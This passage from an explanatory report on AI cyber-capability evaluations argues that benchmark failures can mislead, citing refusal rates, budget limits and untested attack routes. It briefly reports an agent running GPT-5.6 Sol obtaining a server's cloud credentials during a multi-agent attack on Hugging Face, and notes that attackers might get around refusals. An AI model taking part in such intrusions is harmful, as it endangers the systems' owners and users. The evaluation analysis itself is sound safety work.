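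Failures need careful interpretation because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to skill. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts before using a single tool. The paper attributes the score to the model's safety policy and doesn't treat it as evidence that the model lacks capability. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of its attempts and scored 9.4%. Such scores would indicate low risk only if attackers couldn't get around the refusals.

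Tight limits on spending or commands can also make estimates too low. In the same tests, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the tasks with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with $2.10. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed Gemini only 30 commands per challenge. An evaluator who reports a failure should therefore state the limits and whether the agent was still making progress when it reached them.

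Even if a model fails every attempt on a host-based range, that can't establish that it poses little risk of intrusion overall. Suppose an agent fails all 100 attempts. Its true success rate on the range is then probably below 4%, but with 55% of routes untested, its overall rate could still be as high as 57%. To show that the overall rate is below 10%, the evaluator would need evidence that the agent succeeds on fewer than about 18% of the untested routes, even if it never succeeds on the tested ones.

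GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of how such a finding could mislead. It failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet an agent running the same model obtained a server's cloud credentials during the attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of other agents were helping, so this doesn't show that the model could have broken in alone. But a policymaker who took the Zero Energy result to mean that the model posed little risk in general would not have expected it to obtain those credentials.

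An evaluator with only a host-based result could accurately report that the model failed to take over this Windows network within a stated budget, and that the test didn't cover cloud accounts, identity providers or SaaS applications. The result could also support a finding of low risk for a company with a similar network and no cloud services, if the evaluator had ruled out refusals and a tight budget as causes of the failure. AISI itself says few organisations have a network like that.
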